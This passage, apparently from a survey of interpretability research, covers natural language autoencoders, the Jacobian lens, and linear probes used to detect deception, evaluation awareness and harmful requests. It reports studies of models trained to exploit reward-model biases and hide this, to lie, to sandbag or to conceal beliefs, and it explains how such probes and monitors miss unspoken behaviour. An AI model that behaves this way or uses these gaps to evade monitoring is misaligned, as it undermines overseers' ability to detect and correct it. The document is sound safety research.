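This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In early runs, some verbalisers drifted into garbled text while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on Claude-written summaries of the input, and they penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. After training on the summaries alone, the reconstructor explains 30–40% of the activations' variance, and further training raises this to 60–80%.

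Explaining 60% to 80% of the variance is a lot for a short text. A description can run to almost 500 tokens, or roughly 2,000 characters, which carry about 2,000 bits at one bit per character. If the 4,096 activations of the example model were independent and normally distributed with equal variance, no 2,000-bit message could account for more than half of their variance. The higher figures are possible because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The descriptions still miss the remaining 20% to 40%, which could include a property that a linear probe reads easily.

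A good reconstruction could also come from a private code between the two models. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Many of the individual statements are nevertheless false. For a passage about Korean historical records, a description named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. On average, deleting a true statement hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular statement was true. The share of false statements did not fall during training.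 All of these checks concern claims about the input, which can be compared with the text, but there is no such text for checking claims about the network's internal reasoning.

Interventions can help test some of those claims. At the end of the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested that it was planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse, a house and cheese, rebuilt a vector from both the original and edited versions, and steered the model along the difference. The model then often used "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

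Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the method to study evaluation awareness. The model's true state is unobservable here, so they checked whether the readings moved in the right direction. Steering the model towards recognising a test raised the measured awareness, steering it away lowered it, and making the test prompts more realistic never raised it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if the description of any one of 50 sampled tokens suggested it, so these percentages are not calibrated probabilities. In a test involving blackmail, the method detected awareness less often than the model stated it in writing.

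In the most demanding test, an AI auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit known biases of the reward models that score its answers, and to conceal this. One such bias was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive of exploiting reward models in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could use natural language autoencoders, and in under 3% when it had only other tools. SAEs revealed features for individual biases, but not the motive that connected them. The autoencoder results depended heavily on the choice of layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but never reward models.

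Bersia and Gaintseva's result is a concern because Anthropic trained this autoencoder on activations from the suspect model itself. The descriptions could omit a concept that is equally active in every activation, since the reconstructor could add it every time. Here the descriptions did mention the concept, even on general prompts, so the omission is not inevitable.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a verbaliser could infer things that the activation does not encode. They also accept that a language model given the full text would probably do well on most of their quantitative tests, which is close to Li and colleagues' objection. Their main defence is that the verbaliser receives one vector and no question. An oracle asked "Does the model think the user is Russian?" can guess a plausible answer from the question, but a verbaliser that mentions Russian has no such cue.

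### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens ranks single words without using a second language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), a paper from Anthropic, uses the lens to look for concepts that a model is in a position to mention, now or later in the text.

A small change to the activations at one layer changes the final layer's activations, both at the same token and at later ones. For small enough changes the relation is linear, and a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, describes it. The slopes differ from one context to another. Gurnee and colleagues average them over a thousand prompts, all positions in each prompt and all later positions, which gives one matrix J for each layer. They then apply the model's own output matrix U, as if the remaining layers did nothing but multiply by J:

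word scores = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here "norm" is the model's final rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that works less well in early layers.

Apart from the rescaling, each token's score is a weighted sum of the activations, so the lens is a set of about 128,000 linear probes, one for each token in the vocabulary. Their weights come from the average effect on the output instead of from labels. In the example model, at most 4,096 of these probes can be linearly independent. The averaging also loses information. If a direction raises a token's score in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, its average effect is zero and the lens misses it.

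The scores come from average effects, so they do not prove that a concept matters in a particular case. Gurnee and colleagues tested individual cases by swapping concepts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activations' coordinates along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 similar prompts, swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. They took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answers themselves, so the direction for "spider" was not simply encoding the answer "8".

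One experiment bears directly on ordinary probes because it used directions much like those of difference-of-means probes. For each unspoken intermediate concept, the researchers built a direction from differences between average activations, then split it into a part made of at most 25 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 10% to 15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the concept's lens coordinates fixed. Most of a direction that represents a concept can therefore have little to do with how the network reasons with that concept.

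Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens identifies a shared workspace, a small set of representations that many parts of the network can read. About 25 lens directions are active at a time in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the activations' variance. Removing the ten most active directions at each token reduced performance on two-step questions to near zero at the strongest setting, but barely affected simple classification.

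Much of the computation seems to bypass this workspace. When a model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace changed the language it named and the author it gave as an example, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A model can also break lines at the right length without any number appearing in the lens, although numbers do appear when someone asks it for the length. A harmful habit that had become equally automatic might not appear either, and Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring the lens is enough to detect misalignment.

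The lens also splits "prompt injection" into two separate words and doesn't show how the concepts it lists are related. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. Once J is calculated, however, a reading takes little more than a matrix multiplication per layer.

### What the extra width costs

Researchers can estimate the accuracy of a yes-or-no probe by testing it on labelled examples. If it is right on 90% of 1,000 new cases, the standard error is about one percentage point. Written descriptions are harder to check because their claims change from one activation to the next, and nobody has labels for most of those claims. Even if each claim independently had an 80% chance of being true, a description with ten claims would be entirely correct only about 11% of the time. SAE features and lens words are easier to check because each has a fixed direction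 that researchers can test on many inputs, as they would a probe.

Descriptions also take far more computation. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. The researcher has to choose which tokens to examine and may miss the relevant ones.

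A description can suggest a hypothesis that no existing probe would have tested. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Russian came up repeatedly in the descriptions long before the model wrote any, and before any obvious hint in the prompt. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

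## When is a small readout enough?

Someone who already knows what property to look for, and has labelled examples of it, may need only a probe's score rather than a written description of the activations. Similarly, a nurse can act on a thermometer reading without knowing what caused the fever. For detection, the score has to predict the property in the cases where people will rely on it, but the probe can read information that no later layer uses.

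### The pragmatic case

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argues for this kind of work. The team used to aim at reverse-engineering networks completely, but was disappointed with the progress. It now picks a concrete problem, tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting and probes, and judges them by results on a task. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately a few features could rebuild the activations. It now thinks it learned more from tests of usefulness. One such test was whether probes on those features held up better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not.

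*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the approach with Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model at first showed no misaligned behaviour, but the rate rose to roughly 8% when researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness. They did this with only a very incomplete understanding of how the model recognised tests. The DeepMind team acknowledges that it is hard to verify that such a change comes from reduced awareness rather than a side effect of the intervention.

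Probes also take little computation, because they reuse activations the model has already calculated. Anthropic found that linear probes detected attempts to get around a model's safeguards about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the model, while adding almost no computation.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes with language models that read a request and judge whether it seeks help with a cyberattack. The researchers trained the probes discussed below only on short texts, then tested them on both short texts and texts of up to about a million tokens.

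| Method | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long texts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

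The linear probe misses nearly every long attack because averaging dilutes a few high scores. Taking the highest scores instead fixes this but causes more false alarms. The probe the researchers selected, in the third row, is a compromise. It is no longer linear, because it first passes each activation vector through a small neural network. Running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as running a language model. Using it for the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the uncertain 8% gave a lower error than using either alone, although the uncertainty in these figures is large. Google has since drawn on these findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

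In a forum comment, a researcher who worked on the Gemini probes still recommends using a language model for most classification. Probes may be better when cost and speed matter, or when the model's own output might not be trustworthy, as with deception. However, it is hardest to check that a probe works when it is meant to detect deception.

### The cost of checking

In *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* (2026), Boxo argues that these methods only postpone the work of understanding a network. Researchers can build a detector without that understanding, but may need it later to check whether the detector works. Boxo considers probes highly reasonable for detecting harmful requests, where this is a minor problem because people can read a request and check the label themselves. Deception is harder to check because it depends on what the model believes and intends, which its output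 may not reveal.

Researchers usually get examples of deception by instructing or training a model to deceive. A probe fitted to these examples might detect the instruction or a side effect of the training. Setting a threshold also requires scores from honest models, whose outputs may differ from the deceptive model's in length or style. Boxo allows that extensive behavioural tests might be enough to establish the labels.

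Other critics object to the approach as a whole. According to *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Leo Gao defends more ambitious work because deeper understanding is what will carry over when models change. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that progress on a metric crowds out progress in understanding. The DeepMind team similarly warns that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, could do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception.

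One reply to Boxo is that people can block a model's riskiest actions without understanding the model. This seems right when someone can later check which alarms were correct, because the probe's error rates can then be measured regardless of what it responds to. Such checks are rarely possible for deception probes, so the evidence for them depends on how varied the tests are.

### Deception probes

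Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained the best-known deception probes in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They told a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then presented simple factual statements as its own responses. They trained the probe to predict from the activations which instruction the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe could not rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. The score for a new response is the average of the probe's scores across its tokens. AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming in an evaluation. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary responses, the probe caught 96% of the deceptive responses in a role-playing test.

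In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the 96% only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe classifies a response by its average token score. With the threshold set on average scores, the probe caught 73.2%. The correction does not change the AUROC.

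Results on more varied data were worse. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, fitted the same kind of probe to Gemma 2 9B and tested it on ten datasets. AUROC averaged 0.689. It was 0.984 when the model had explicit instructions to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.374 when the model was under pressure to contradict facts it knew. Probes fitted to each dataset's own examples scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the main problem was transfer from one kind of deception to another.

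Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained 2.7%. Natarajan and colleagues raised the average AUROC to 0.797 by picking the best wording for each dataset, but this figure is optimistic because they picked the wording after seeing the test results. A single probe chosen beforehand reached 0.721. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and fitting a probe for it, which is sensible if you can predict which kind you will face.

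*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found even larger differences between kinds of lie in Mistral Small 3.1. The table gives the AUROC of a linear probe fitted to other data and of one fitted to half of each test set and tested on the other half.

| Kind of lie | Fitted to other data | Fitted to the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false about itself | 0.84 | 1.00 |
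| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer to a question on a hazardous subject | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.95 |

The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the probes in the second column read the activations after a further question about whether the response was deceptive. Even so, the first probe ranked most pairs in the last row the wrong way round. Reversing its score would fix that row but ruin its result in the first row. A quadratic probe did no better on the last row, scoring 0.12.

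Some of the labels are doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the third test, using responses from a different model, and its answers differed from the labels on 34% of the responses marked as lies. But random labelling errors pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot by themselves explain a score of 0.31.

In a more trustworthy test, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something and checked the models' written reasoning for signs of the hidden belief. One model took its user to be a woman and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender. Probes like Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 on these models, compared with 0.85 when researchers prompted the original models to lie. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still helped distinguish lies from honest answers, but the threshold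 was in the wrong place. Probes that read the model's answer to "did you lie in the last message?" did somewhat better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.65.

### Evidence in the text

A probe can also succeed by detecting something anyone could read in the text. If a system prompt tells a model to underperform, the activations will reflect that instruction. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) examines this for deliberate underperformance, sycophancy and bias. Removing the tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

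When models were trained to behave in these ways without putting it into words, AUROC was 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 when the text contained evidence of the behaviour. For underperformance it was 0.51, compared with 0.89. A score of 0.51 removes much of the reason for using this probe, because a language model reading the transcript could probably catch the cases where the text reveals the behaviour. The activations may still contain some trace of the behaviour that this probe does not detect.

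Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that such probes were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were nearly as good. When they fitted a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to one set of harmful requests, it caught only 29% of the requests in another set. They then made requests harmless while keeping the phrasing, turning "How to make a bomb" into a question about bread. In one test, a Llama probe still flagged 79% of the harmless versions, but only 4% after they were paraphrased.

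### Rare behaviours

Even a detector with low error rates will give mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a detector flags 95% of responses with the behaviour and 1% of those without it, and the behaviour occurs in one response out of 10,000. The table shows the expected results for a million responses.

| | Behaviour present | Behaviour absent | Share with the behaviour |
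|---|---|---|---|
| All responses | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by one detector | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by two, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Flagged by two, with shared errors | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |

Fewer than one in 100 of the first detector's alarms are right. In general, if a share p of responses show the behaviour, and the detector catches a share s of them and wrongly flags a share f of the others, then

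share of alarms that are right = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The alarm is still informative, since the behaviour is about 94 times as likely in a flagged response as in responses overall. A second check that takes more time or compute then only has to examine the flagged responses, which are about 1% of the total.

If the second check has the same error rates and its errors are independent, nearly half of the responses that both flag show the behaviour, but the pair catches only 90% of cases. In the last row, the errors are not independent. The second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, as could happen if both detectors react to alarming words in harmless requests, and so it hardly helps. A check that works differently is therefore likely to add more than another probe fitted to the same examples.

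In the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic uses a linear probe to screen every exchange with the model. A probe and a separate language-model classifier then re-examine the flagged exchanges together. This pair detects harmful exchanges better than either part alone, apparently because the two pick up different signals. On real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, or five in 10,000, and used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier. The paper does not report how common harmful exchanges are. If one in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of the flagged exchanges could be harmful.

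Confirming a very low rate of false alarms takes a large test. If a detector flags none of 1,000 harmless responses, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, if the detector catches 95% of cases, only 3% of its alarms for the behaviour in the table would be correct. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless responses without a false alarm, and they have to resemble the responses the detector will be used on.

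### What to test first

Testing a probe on new examples from the same dataset doesn't show whether it will work on new topics. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), probes had an AUROC of 0.998 in the ordinary test, but between 0.81 and 0.92 when the researchers held out a whole dataset. Some probes remain useful when the text changes. *Legible Failures* (2026) describes one that detects when a model mixes up which details in a text belong together. In all six models tested, it detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did, even with new vocabulary, new filler text or more distracting material.

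When a probe fails on new data, the activations may still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) finds that probes for whether an answer is correct can work well when researchers fit a separate probe to each kind of data. The relation between the activations and correctness changes from one kind to another. Refitting can therefore help, but it requires labels for the new data.

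A probe may still work well after the model is updated. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two later versions of each model. Further training had rotated the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one by 17 to 35 degrees. But on prompts like those used for fitting, AUROC changed by no more than 0.03, partly because the direction had turned towards dimensions in which the prompts hardly vary. All the scores could still shift together, which could change the false alarm rate without changing AUROC, so the threshold needs to be rechecked after each update.

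Tsatsos used prompts in which alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, such as questions about killing a person and killing a Python process. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the advantage was 0.03 to 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but were not. The probes evidently detect more than the words, but they also respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful.

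Probes can also clearly outperform a text baseline. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) uses probes to predict when a safety classifier is wrong. Across six combinations of classifier and dataset, the probes caught 29% to 81% of the unsafe items that the classifier had missed, while a baseline using words and phrases caught 7% to 56%. The probes' catch rate was at least 21.6 percentage points higher in every combination.

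**Labels that match the property of interest.** Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why such labels are hard to get for deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may have learned a reflex, with no intention to mislead. A model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. Some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. A probe could separate all of these cases from ordinary honesty and still miss strategic deception.

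A probe's labels can be accurate but describe a different property from the one its user needs to predict. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one. Linear probes detected the replacement with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested. But the models sometimes still reached the right final answer, and the same probes were close to chance at predicting when they would. Someone who wants a probe to warn of wrong final answers has to fit and test it on labels for wrong final answers.
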